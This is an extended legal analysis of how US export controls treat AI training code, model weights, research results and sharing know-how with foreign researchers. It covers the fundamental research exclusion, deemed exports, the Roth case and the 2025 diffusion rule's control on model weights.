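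The company puts its training script in a repository that anyone can download from, under an ordinary open-source licence, so the code is published too. The licence may require users to keep the company's name on copies, but BIS disregards such normal uses of copyright. If the repository contains encryption code that the company invented, the company should check whether it has to send the notification described above.

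Engineers often keep working on a private copy after the release. Their later improvements are unpublished until the company posts them, even if they change only a few lines. If the company closes the repository after a month, there is a good argument that the version that was public remains published, though BIS has not said so explicitly. The definition sets no minimum time and contains no rule for withdrawing material.

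Anyone can download the weights after clicking to accept a licence. The licence forbids using the model to develop weapons, and it requires anyone who passes on a copy to attach the same terms. This analysis assumes that the weights are technology or software, which is debatable.

The company has a good case that the weights are published. The whole public can get them and pass them on, and restricting how people use the model does not restrict who may have it. BIS treats encryption source code similarly: it stays "publicly available" even if commercial users must agree to pay a royalty. An opposing lawyer would point out that users are not entirely free to pass the weights on, because they must impose the company's terms on the next person. The definition makes no exception for mild restrictions. The royalty rule also applies only to encryption source code, and BIS might have written it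 because the general test did not clearly give the same answer.

The company's reading seems better, but the question is unsettled. Neither section 734.7 nor BIS's 2016 answers on published technology mention use restrictions, and the drafters were thinking of journals, libraries and websites.

Small changes to the licence terms could alter the answer. A term that forbids users to share the weights at all looks like the kind of restriction that the definition rules out. The company could reply that novels are published even though their copyright notices forbid copying. This reply is weaker if the ban is a promise in a contract and not just a refusal of permission under copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights.

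Gating a download raises the separate question of whether the public can get the weights. A form that collects an email address and admits everyone is not very different from a library's front desk. If employees review each application and turn some people away, it is hard to describe the weights as available to the public. The company might cite BIS's guidance on conferences that select their audience by competence, but BIS wrote it for gatherings, not downloads. A company may reject everyone from China out of caution about export controls, but excluding part of the public weakens its claim that the controls do not apply.

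Whether model weights are published has mattered much less since BIS removed the entry for them in November 2026. Unpublished weights are probably EAR99, so most people can receive them without a licence, though BIS could still impose a requirement on the company by letter. If the weights are published under the ordinary definition, they would fall outside the EAR, so such a letter would not cover them.

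Whether the reward model is published depends on what "on request" means. If the company sends it to everyone who asks, with no conditions, the company can argue that this is unlimited distribution. The thesis example makes that argument risky, because BIS did not accept that a document is published merely because it exists somewhere in an institution. If the company chooses who receives the reward model, it is clearly unpublished, and each transfer to a foreign recipient is an export, probably of an EAR99 item.

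The submission route could help if the recipient is conducting fundamental research and the company intends to make the reward model public, but not if the company wants to share the file with a few academics indefinitely and never post it. The simplest solution is to put the reward model in the public repository before answering any requests.

The company has not released any of the environments, so they are unpublished. The paper's description of how they work is public, but the broken programs, hidden tests and scoring code are not, so the paper doesn't include everything a competitor would need to repeat the method. If the company later sells the environments to a foreign customer, it has to answer the usual export-control questions about classification, destination and use.

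A researcher in Singapore calls a paper's author because her training runs keep collapsing. What he tells her can be a release under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, just as an email can. But he can explain anything in the paper or the public code, in different words and at any length, because that information is not subject to the EAR.

If the researcher asks for the learning rate that the paper omitted and the author answers from private notes, he releases unpublished technology. That technology is very likely EAR99, so he needs no licence if the researcher works at an ordinary university, but he could not assume the same for a researcher at a listed institute. He also cannot easily treat the answer as a submission for publication unless the company intends to publish the learning rate.

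He could instead add the number to the paper and then return her call. The company could also hold an online session where anyone interested can attend, ask questions and take notes. Anything the engineers said there, including the learning rate, would count as published.

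## What does the fundamental research exclusion protect?

The fundamental research exclusion puts results outside the EAR before they are published, provided that the researchers are free to publish them. For example, a research group may work on a training method for a year before it posts a paper. The exclusion for published information does not yet apply during that year, but the fundamental research exclusion can cover last week's results when a member emails them to a collaborator in Toronto.

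### The dispute over Soviet access to American science

The policy behind the exclusion dates from the early 1980s, when Reagan administration officials argued that the Soviet Union was using open American science to improve its weapons. In 1981 the presidents of five research universities protested to the government about its use of export rules to restrict teaching and research. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to papers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about a hundred of them.

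In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, which became known as the Corson report. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired much useful American technology, but found that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication. It recommended classifying research that clearly needed secrecy and leaving nearly all other research unrestricted.

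The panel allowed for a small grey area in between, where the government might keep some foreign nationals off a project it funded and ask to see manuscripts, but could not block their publication. Research belonged there only if the field was moving quickly from science to application, the work had military uses, the Soviet Union stood to gain a significant military benefit soon, and no country with looser controls could supply the same information. A general method for training language models would probably fail the last condition today, since Chinese laboratories publish their own methods.

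President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), of 21 September 1985, made classification the means of controlling information from federally funded fundamental research. It barred restrictions on unclassified research except where a statute provided for them.

Because of its exception for statutes, NSDD-189 limits the agencies that fund research but does not put unclassified research beyond the EAR. When BIS was rewriting its definitions, a commenter argued that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded. BIS replied in 2016 that this was incorrect, because the EAR give it authority over unclassified technology too. Fundamental research is protected from the EAR by section 734.8 of those regulations, which BIS can amend like the rest.

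The directive still appears to be in force. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in a 2008 memo, after complaints that restrictions on unclassified research had grown since the attacks of September 2001. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (2008), the department opposed managing fundamental research in ways that restrict publication or foreign researchers. In a 2010 memo, also reported by the Federation, Under Secretary Ashton Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security requires control.

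COGR (2025) describes a further reaffirmation in Defense Department guidance cleared for release in August 2025. Under that guidance, the department presumes that the basic research it funds and applied research on university campuses are fundamental. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still uses NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research in its guide to vetting research proposals (Department of War, 2026).

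### What section 734.8 covers

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that come out of fundamental research, at any stage of the work, if the researchers intend to publish them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must also not have agreed to any restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS amended part 734 again in November 2026, but its summary of that rule describes no change to the research exclusion.

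NSDD-189 refers to "basic and applied" research. BIS dropped both words in 2016 because it thought they required extra interpretation without changing any outcome. The same test therefore applies to studying why reinforcement learning works and to building an agent that books flights.

The words "arises during" extend the exclusion beyond the final result to a failed training run, a half-trained model, and a phone call explaining why the scores collapsed. BIS's 2015 draft mentioned only technology. Thirty-two commenters objected, some pointing out that researchers can write up findings in computer language as well as in English. BIS then added software, so a group's training script qualifies. It refused to add commodities, so a custom chip the group builds during the same project remains subject to the EAR.

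Results count as "intended to be published" under section 734.8 "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" them without restriction, even if there is no finished manuscript. The researcher in Singapore who asked a company's engineer for a missing learning rate would have had an easier time with a university author, who could probably answer from private notes if nothing stopped him from publishing the number. An opposing lawyer could reply that "intended" must mean more than "permitted", and that the author never meant to publish the number.

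Researchers still count as free to publish if they allow certain reviews before publication. A review solely to protect patent rights is permitted if it delays publication only temporarily. A sponsor may also review a paper solely to catch proprietary information that it gave the researchers and that they might reveal by accident. A sponsor that also checks for unflattering results has gone beyond the permitted purpose.

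Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres may go through their institution's own system for releasing papers. A university group might also volunteer for government review, perhaps because its AI agent proved good at breaking into computers. Its results still count as intended for publication when the group releases them in line with the review and any resulting controls.

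The exclusion does not cover controlled material that researchers receive for their work. Suppose a chip company lends a research group its unpublished circuit designs so that the group can train a model to lay out circuits. If the designs needed a licence for export to China before the loan, they still need one afterwards, even though the group may freely share what it learns about training the model. Six commenters on BIS's draft objected that a note on inputs would arbitrarily narrow fundamental research, but BIS kept the principle and simplified the wording.

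The ITAR version is narrower because it covers only basic and applied research in science and engineering at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. Company laboratories and foreign universities cannot use it. It also lacks the EAR's list of permitted reviews. University research stops being fundamental if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and applies specific controls on access and dissemination.

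The ITAR also place the exclusion inside their definition of "public domain", which begins with information that "is published", so a cautious lawyer may doubt whether the exclusion protects results still awaiting publication. For AI researchers, these limits matter only when the work concerns a defense article, such as a missile's target-recognition model. Eleven commenters told BIS that differing standards for prepublication review would make compliance difficult.

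### How a project loses the exclusion

Research most clearly loses the exclusion when its contract lets the sponsor withhold results. The researchers have accepted a restriction and are no longer free to publish, even if the sponsor never withholds anything. Universities therefore have good reason to give sponsors a period for comment but no power to block publication.

In government-funded research, section 734.8 treats a ban on non-citizen participants as a specific national security control, like a review in which an agency can refuse permission to publish. The results can still qualify once the group has satisfied all the controls and is free to publish. A general reminder in the contract to obey export law is not a specific control, so it does not prevent the results from qualifying.

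Section 734.8 does not separately address a private sponsor's ban on researchers of a particular nationality. Suppose a company bars Chinese nationals from a project to protect its trade secrets but lets the group publish everything. The definition does not cover research if the researchers have accepted "restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons", and it does not limit those words to restrictions on publication. The university could reasonably answer that BIS described the core of the definition as research that people will publish and share without restriction, but it would be safer refusing a clause that imposes such a ban.

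Research can lose the exclusion without any outsider being involved. If a professor decides in March to keep her best reward code for a start-up she is founding, the code is subject to the EAR from then on. The copy she emailed to a colleague in Seoul in February was not subject to the EAR when she sent it. Results qualify for the exclusion again once every restriction on publishing them has expired or been removed.

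For most AI training methods, losing the exclusion does not create a licence requirement, because the method would then very likely be classified as EAR99. The exclusion matters far more to a group that designs advanced AI chips, because its technology may match an entry on the control list.

### Can a company laboratory use it?

Under the EAR, a company's research can qualify as fundamental research. BIS removed most references to the type of institution in 2016, and the same criteria now apply to universities and companies. BIS still presumes that university research is fundamental, but the presumption fails if the work does not meet the definition. A company does not get this presumption and has to show that its work qualifies.

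The harder requirement for an AI company to meet is freedom to publish. If managers must approve every paper, researchers are not free to publish until the managers agree. Before 2016, the EAR had a separate provision on business research, under which results qualified only when, and to the extent that, the researchers were free to release them. BIS rewrote the exclusion in 2016 but did not intend to change its scope. A company's results therefore probably qualify once the company clears them for release, so the exclusion is useful only between clearance and publication, which may be a single day.

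A company gets more from the exclusion if it commits at the start to publishing everything from a project. Its staff can then exchange drafts, code and half-trained models with colleagues abroad for months, much as a university group can. The provision on sponsor review fits poorly when a company reviews its own employees' papers, because it protects information a sponsor gave the researchers, not secrets the researchers discovered themselves.

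Many companies publish a result but withhold the settings and practice environments that produced it. As with the software-repair release, the withheld material remains subject to the EAR even though the paper is not. Neither the research exclusion nor the exclusion for published information requires a paper to contain enough detail for someone to repeat the work, so a company can publish a graph of impressive results with a vague description without changing the legal status of the paper or the withheld material.

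A lawyer for the government might argue that a project is not fundamental research if the company always withholds the parts that matter. This would not affect the paper, which counts as published either way. It could affect material that the company has neither published nor deliberately withheld, such as the logs of failed runs. The words "to the extent" in section 734.8 support assessing each part of a project separately, but a company that is routinely secretive would have trouble showing that its staff were ever free to publish the logs.

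### A university group and its sponsor

A software company gives a university group in Michigan its unpublished training code and free computing time. The group plans to train an agent that fills in web forms and to publish a paper about the work. The contract gives the company thirty days to check the draft for its proprietary information, but no power to stop publication.

The company's code is an input, so it remains subject to the EAR. Showing it to a foreign member of the group can be an export, though it would rarely need a licence. The computing time does not affect the exclusion, because the company has not asked for control over the results in return.

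By June the group has written new reward code, found settings that work and trained a promising agent. All of this arose during the research, and the group is free to publish it, so a student can send it to her collaborator in Toronto without considering the EAR. The main training script is a modified copy of the company's, and the company's original lines are subject to the EAR, so she sends only the group's changes, which are outside it.

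The company reads the draft in August and finds twenty lines of its own code in an appendix. It may ask the group to remove them. It also asks the group to leave out a learning rate that the students found themselves. The group can refuse, but if it agrees, the learning rate becomes subject to the EAR. The rest of the results should keep their status.

In September the company asks the group to delay posting the paper. If the company wants sixty days to file a patent application, section 734.8 allows that. If it wants the group to wait until the company's product goes on sale in March, the request alone doesn't affect the exclusion, because the contract gives the company no right to insist and the group can still post the paper.

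Suppose the group agrees to delay publication out of gratitude for the computing time. The university can argue that delay alone does not forfeit the exclusion, because BIS's 2015 draft required freedom to publish without restriction "or delay", and BIS removed those two words after a commenter explained that papers are often late for reasons unrelated to their content. But this delay does relate to the content, and the group accepted it for a commercial reason. The patent provision also allows only a temporary delay, a limit that would mean little if agreeing to a delay never forfeited the exclusion.

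On a cautious reading, the results are subject to the EAR from September until March, when the restriction expires and the exclusion applies again. The student can probably still send them to Toronto without a licence. She would need one to send the same unpublished results to an institute on the Entity List, although the EAR did not require one in June. If the group had instead promised to wait for the company's consent, the exclusion would apply again only once the company gave it.

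### The research-security rules of 2025 and 2026

A project can be outside the EAR and still break the conditions of its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* distinguishes export controls and classification, which restrict information, from research-security policies, which are mostly meant to identify and reduce risks in federally funded research. Congress and the agencies have tightened research-security policies considerably since 2025.

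The change is largest at the Pentagon. Defense authorisation laws for fiscal years 2025 and 2026 bar it from funding fundamental research that a university conducts with institutions on its "1286 list". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 added a ban on collaborating with listed Chinese military companies or using their equipment, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

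The Department of War's guide to vetting proposals now applies the ban to institutions on thirteen lists, including the Entity List. The ban covers their employees and equipment, so a group that trained its agent on Huawei's chips could lose its Pentagon funding even if it published all its code. But a paper co-written in the last five years with someone at a listed institution requires only measures to reduce the risk, and is not enough on its own to refuse funding.

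If the Michigan group had held a Pentagon grant and added a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to the project in June, it could have sent her the unpublished results without a licence under the EAR, because the exclusion does not depend on the recipient's country or employer. The funding ban would still have applied to the collaboration unless the Pentagon waived it.

Concern in Congress helped create this pressure. A 2025 report by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party counted roughly 1,400 Pentagon-funded publications over two years that acknowledged collaboration with Chinese organisations. Over 700 involved bodies linked to China's defence research and industry. COGR, which summarised the report for universities, noted concerns about the accuracy of the underlying data. The figures are also not evidence that anyone broke export law, because the EAR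 would not have covered results that researchers were free to publish.

In 2026 the Department of War ordered thirty American institutions to audit their ties with listed foreign bodies, assess the exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research, and end problematic partnerships. The institutions had to report by 31 August to remain eligible for future federal research funding. By October, universities were cutting foreign research ties to comply, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) also calls for automated vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

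Civilian agencies have added conditions too. Since September 2025, the National Institutes of Health has barred anyone in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from a senior role on its grants. Such programs reward researchers for acts such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding their affiliations.

The funding bans might also count as national security controls under section 734.8. The section's examples of such controls include restrictions on the participation of "categories of persons", which arguably covers a bar on employees of listed universities. A Pentagon-funded group that obeys the bar and remains free to publish should still have the exclusion for its results, because it has complied with the control. If the grant also let an agency block the paper, the group would have to wait for that agency's permission.

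## When does sharing know-how with a foreign researcher count as an export?

Researchers who are free to publish their results can share them with a colleague of any nationality. A company that keeps its training recipe private has less freedom, because it can export the recipe without sending anything abroad. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads it in San Francisco, that counts as an export to China under the EAR. This makes little practical difference for most AI training methods, because the company could also send the recipe to an ordinary business in Shanghai without a licence.

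Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a release to a foreign person in the United States is an export (paragraph (a)(2)). The export is to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency (paragraph (b)).

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023), a company needs a licence for a deemed export only if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a licence. A lawyer can therefore analyse the transfer like any other export, with the employee's home country as the destination.

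### Whose nationality matters, and which one

US citizens and lawful permanent residents (green card holders) are not foreign persons. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* adds "protected individuals" under immigration law, a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. Students and employees on temporary visas are foreign persons. If three engineers were born in Beijing, and one is a naturalised American, one has a green card and one has a work visa, the rule applies only to the third, and only until she becomes a permanent resident.

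When a person has ties to several foreign countries, BIS's general policy is to treat a release to them as an export to the country whose citizenship or permanent residency they obtained most recently (*Deemed Exports FAQs*). If an engineer grew up in China and became a Canadian citizen in 2020, a release to her is an export to Canada, even if she still has family and property in China.

It can be hard to tell whether someone is a permanent resident of another country, since countries define the status differently. In 2016, four commenters raised problems with the deemed-export rule, especially this one. BIS agreed that the comments had merit but found the issues too wide-ranging to resolve in that rule.

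The same idea applies at a company's foreign offices. If the London office of an American laboratory shows a US-origin recipe to a Chinese employee, the release is a "deemed reexport", as Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* explains.

The ITAR are much stricter about nationality than the EAR, under which the Canadian engineer counts as Canadian. Under the ITAR, a release of technical data in the United States counts as an export to every country where the foreign person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Releasing data to the engineer would therefore also be an export to China, even if she gave up her Chinese citizenship years ago. The State Department's policy is to deny licences for China, so an American manufacturer probably could not get permission to show her its missile guidance data.

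### What counts as a release

Under section 734.15 of the EAR, an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person is a release, and so is an oral or written exchange of either with a foreign person. A demonstration, a briefing, a site visit or a conversation over lunch can therefore be a release.

The word "reveals" limits what counts as a release. When BIS wrote the definition in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily sufficient" to release the technology behind it. For example, a visitor who walks past a rack of servers has not learned how to train a model on them. BIS also said that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. If an employee has permission to open a folder of training recipes but never opens it, no deemed export has occurred.

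Three commenters wanted the regulation to say that an inspection must "actually" or "substantively" reveal technology. BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear. The meaning of "not necessarily" can still be disputed. A glance at a server rack reveals very little, but someone can read a page of training settings and remember the important ones in less than a minute. A company that relies on the point about potential access would also want logs showing who opened which files.

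The rule on sharing passwords applies only to someone who knows that a release will result. Using a password to obtain technology requires the same authorisation as exporting it, and BIS noted that this provision has no knowledge requirement. An employee who borrows a login to copy a controlled recipe for a foreign colleague therefore cannot defend himself by saying he did not know what was in the file.

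### Source code, object code and weights

The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, probably because it is hard to work out a program's method from it, while a programmer can learn the method by reading the source code. A foreign employee in California may therefore use a compiled training program whose source code she would need a licence to read. The exception applies only to releases inside the United States, so emailing the compiled program to Shanghai is still an ordinary export.

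The exception helps AI laboratories less than it seems to, because an employee who can run a training script can usually read it too. Engineers write most training code in Python and usually run it from the source files.

Model weights are harder to classify. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 *Harvard Law Review* essay, concludes that access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology, which would include access by employees who work with the weights directly. A lawyer for the company could respond that weights are more like object code, since people can run them but cannot read the training method from them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic made public a separate dispute over whether someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model receives a release.

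### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The best-known criminal case about sharing know-how with foreign students arose under the ITAR. J. Reece Roth was an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee who specialised in plasmas, which are electrically charged gases. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which could help steer a military drone by changing the airflow over its wings. Roth worked on the project as a subcontractor and used graduate students as research assistants, including Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen, and Sirous Nourgostar, an Iranian citizen.

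The controlled data was supposed to stay with an American student, but this separation failed as the students worked together and exchanged results. In 2006 the university's export control officer warned Roth that the work was subject to export controls. He still travelled to China with project material, and while there, he had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

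Roth argued that the ITAR did not control the data and that he had not wilfully broken the law. In September 2008 a jury convicted him on eighteen counts, most of them for exporting technical data without a licence. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009.

In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the government had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The export control officer's warning was therefore very damaging to him. The court upheld the convictions.

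Prosecutors did not need to show that the Chinese or Iranian military had obtained anything. Dai was doing work his professor had assigned, and much of the illegal exporting took place in Tennessee.

The case is a serious warning to a professor who trains a flight controller for a military drone under a contract that restricts access to the data, but it has little relevance to most academic AI research, which involves no defense article.

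### Three recipes in one laboratory

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins a laboratory in San Francisco that trains coding models. In her first week she wants to read three documents.

The first is a training recipe that the laboratory posted on its website last year. Because the recipe is published, she and employees of any other nationality can read it and discuss it with colleagues without a licence.

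The second is an internal recipe for reinforcement learning, which is classified as EAR99. Letting her open it counts as an export to China, but the laboratory needs no licence unless an end-user rule or an is-informed letter requires one. Her citizenship alone is not evidence that she is collecting the recipe for a Chinese military-intelligence body.

BIS has no control on general training methods, so the third recipe needs a hypothetical one. If BIS added an entry for recipes that produce very capable coding models, and required a licence for China but not for the United Kingdom, the laboratory would need a licence before the Chinese employee could read the recipe. A British colleague on the same kind of visa could read it immediately.

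While BIS considered the application, the laboratory would have to keep the recipe from reaching her by any route. It could easily block her access to a folder, but her colleagues would also have to avoid discussing the listed settings in front of her, showing her the training script, or asking her to diagnose a failed run if that meant reading the recipe. On a small team that shares one code repository and talks all day, she might be unable to do her job.

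The requirement would no longer apply if she became a permanent resident or a British citizen, or if the laboratory published the recipe. BIS might also have included an exemption for deemed exports when it wrote the new entry, as it has done for some of its most important recent controls.

### Licences and the people they affect

The licensing figures in BIS's annual reports are totals for all export licences and do not show how many involved foreign staff. The *BIS Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* lists 37,943 applications processed that year, of which BIS approved 85 per cent, denied 2 per cent and returned the rest without action. The average application took 38 days. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications and the average rose to 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS notes that this is still well below the statutory benchmark of 90 days.

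BIS has compiled separate deemed-export statistics for 2018 to 2022. For a rough idea of scale, the older *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* from BIS records 1,016 deemed-export cases, compared with 1,026 the year before. Most involved technology that BIS controlled only for national security reasons, in fields such as semiconductor manufacturing, telecommunications and computers. Chinese citizens have historically been the largest group of foreign nationals needing deemed-export licences.

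A listed control on training recipes could affect a large part of the AI workforce. MacroPolo, a think tank, examined the backgrounds of leading AI researchers using papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* estimated that 38 per cent of the top researchers working at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, 37 per cent in the United States and the rest in other countries.

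This is only a proxy for the foreign-born share, because some people leave their country of birth to study and others emigrate as children. It overstates the number of researchers the deemed-export rule would cover, since many now have green cards or American passports. Even so, a laboratory that needed a license for every Chinese citizen on a visa could have to file many applications.

### Talent and transfers

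The strongest evidence that deemed-export controls are burdensome is that BIS has chosen not to apply them to some very sensitive technology. In October 2022 it imposed new licence requirements on exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology, but it excluded deemed exports. An American chip company therefore needs no licence under those requirements to show the technology to a Chinese engineer in the United States, though it may need one if the technology is also controlled for another reason.

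BIS officials said the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk of unlawful transfers to China, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian* (2024). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy had cleared the decision. When BIS asked for public comment, most respondents who addressed the exemption supported it. They warned that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt long-term projects.

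BIS took a similar approach in September 2024, when it added controls on quantum computing and on an advanced type of transistor. It excluded some deemed exports and created a general licence for others, which lets companies share the technology if they report to the government each year. According to JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor*, the general licence for the transistor technology covers foreign employees and contractors from certain countries, including China, if the company had hired them by 6 September 2024. The January 2025 diffusion rule also exempted certain employees from its control on model weights.

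Companies complain about the licences that remain. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports a survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association whose members have an interest in looser controls. Only twenty companies answered one of the questions, and seven of them (35 per cent) cited delays in deemed-export licences. Companies also described unjustified rejections and trouble recruiting foreign nationals. Neither the survey nor the public comments measured how many researchers turned down or left American jobs.

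Some employees do take technology to China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese national, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies.

The Ding case shows that the danger is real, but it is weaker evidence for licensing employees by nationality. Ding's job required access to sensitive systems, and BIS might well have approved a licence for an engineer with an ordinary record at a large American company. Trade-secret law already prohibited what he did. The deemed-export licence requirement would also not apply to a thief who was an American citizen or permanent resident.

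The inspector general argued in 2023 that the exemption for advanced chips removes a check, because BIS uses the information in licence applications to judge whether a particular person should receive a technology. BIS relies partly on companies' own systems for tracking what foreign nationals can see, but it has no programme to test whether those systems work. BIS officials answered that companies already have good reasons to protect their technology, since a leak could ruin the business or lead to prosecution.

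This gap in oversight dates back to at least 2002, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Commerce Department monitor whether employers obeyed the security conditions in their deemed-export licences. In 2011 the GAO found that the department still had no programme to do so. In 2022 it reported that BIS had not fully assessed the risk of unauthorised transfers at universities. The inspector general's reports identify a risk of transfers to China through the chip exemption but give no count of actual transfers.

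In the 2024 audit, the inspector general also accepted the exemption as a policy decision. Without asking BIS to end it, the inspector general recommended a plan to reduce the resulting risk. BIS had earlier declined to write such a plan, but in August 2024 it agreed with the recommendation and promised more outreach to chip companies. The inspector general replied that BIS still could not be certain the companies' controls worked unless it assessed them.

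If BIS ever lists a training method, the case for a similar exemption will be at least as strong as it was for chips. A company can keep particular people from opening chip design files, but AI teams share much of what they know in conversation. Inspecting how laboratories limit and log access to their most valuable training recipes would address theft by employees of any nationality, without excluding Chinese engineers from team discussions of details such as learning rates.

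## How did the 2025 diffusion rule treat model weights?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced AI chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of very large models. The entry exempted published weights and did not cover architectures, code or training recipes. BIS never enforced the rule and removed the entry on 19 November 2026.

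### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The rule's entry for model weights applied to the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". "Parameters" meant any values learned during training, so the term included the weights but not a learning rate, which engineers choose.

Operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, and the control list explained how to count them. In a simple network with N weights, each piece of training data takes 2N operations to produce an output and another 4N to work out how to adjust the weights, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with one trillion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion pieces of data. For a language model, these pieces are short fragments of text called tokens.

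The rule's count of training operations included pre-training and all later training, so a company could not stay below 10²⁶ operations by splitting one run into stages. The count excluded data collection and curation.

A special rule applied to training data generated by another model. Companies often train a small model on a large model's answers, which is a cheap way to give it some of the large model's ability. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the company also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished too, the company had to add the operations used to train that model.

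Suppose a company trains a closed model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then trains a small model with 2 × 10²⁵, half of them on private answers from the closed model. The small model's total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the entry covers it. If the company had published the answers, it would have counted only the 2 × 10²⁵.

Read literally, the special rule could also have affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The entry treated different versions of a model as a single data-generation model, so the operations used to produce those attempts might also have counted.

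### Who needed a licence

The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, unless the exporter could use a new licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The exception was for companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Such a company could keep the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, so a Japanese company could store them in Brazil.

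The storage facility had to meet strict security conditions. For example, the operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any interface. If someone could copy the weights out through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, secured connection for tasks such as running or fine-tuning the model.

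BIS contradicted itself in the rule's explanatory preamble. It wrote in one passage that it would presume denial for every licence application involving covered weights, and in another that it would presume approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, set a presumption of denial only for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed countries. A Brazilian hospital group would therefore probably have been refused.

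BIS justified this strictness by arguing that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and that weights are so easy to copy that one diversion could spread them around the world. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build into their products.

The rule put no new restrictions on using the models remotely, whether through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The Brazilian hospital group could still have sent questions to a model whose weights it was not allowed to hold.

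The rule also exempted many foreign employees from the deemed-export requirement. A company based in the United States or a listed partner country could show covered weights to its "permanent regular employees" without a licence, whatever their nationality. For example, a Chinese engineer with a permanent job at a San Francisco laboratory could have worked on the weights directly. In the preamble, BIS described the exemption as covering "persons employed" by these companies, but the regulation was narrower and might have excluded short-term visitors.

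The employee exemption also suggests that BIS saw weights as technology rather than object code, because the deemed-export rule already excludes object code. BIS placed 4E091 in the technology group of the control list and called its contents "technology", although it had described AI models as software programs in the preamble. A lawyer who compares weights to object code has to explain why BIS thought employees needed an exemption.

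### Models trained outside the United States

A foreign direct product rule applies the EAR to certain items made abroad with US technology or equipment. The diffusion rule created one for model weights. It applied when a developer trained a 4E091 model outside the United States on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR.

If a French company had trained a closed model in Paris with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on American-designed chips, the weights would have been subject to the EAR, and the company would have needed a US licence to send them to a Brazilian customer. Further training on other chips would not have changed this. The product rule would not have applied to a developer that used only chips not subject to the EAR.

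BIS justified this reach by arguing that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. It wanted to reduce the risk that US technology would help produce models that reached hostile users.

The rule also warned cloud providers about customers with foreign parent companies. If an American provider trained a covered model for the US subsidiary of, say, an Indian company, BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send the weights to its parent without a licence. The provider was supposed to ask about the customer's export plans and risked liability for aiding a violation.

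### The two notes

Two notes to the entry limited its scope. Note 1 began by exempting published weights, which restated existing law.

If a company downloads a published model and trains it further in private, the resulting weights are unpublished, so the ordinary exclusion does not cover them. The rest of Note 1 exempted them anyway, unless the additional training used more operations than 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25 per cent of a figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. BIS wanted people to be able to adapt open models to beneficial uses without falling under the control.

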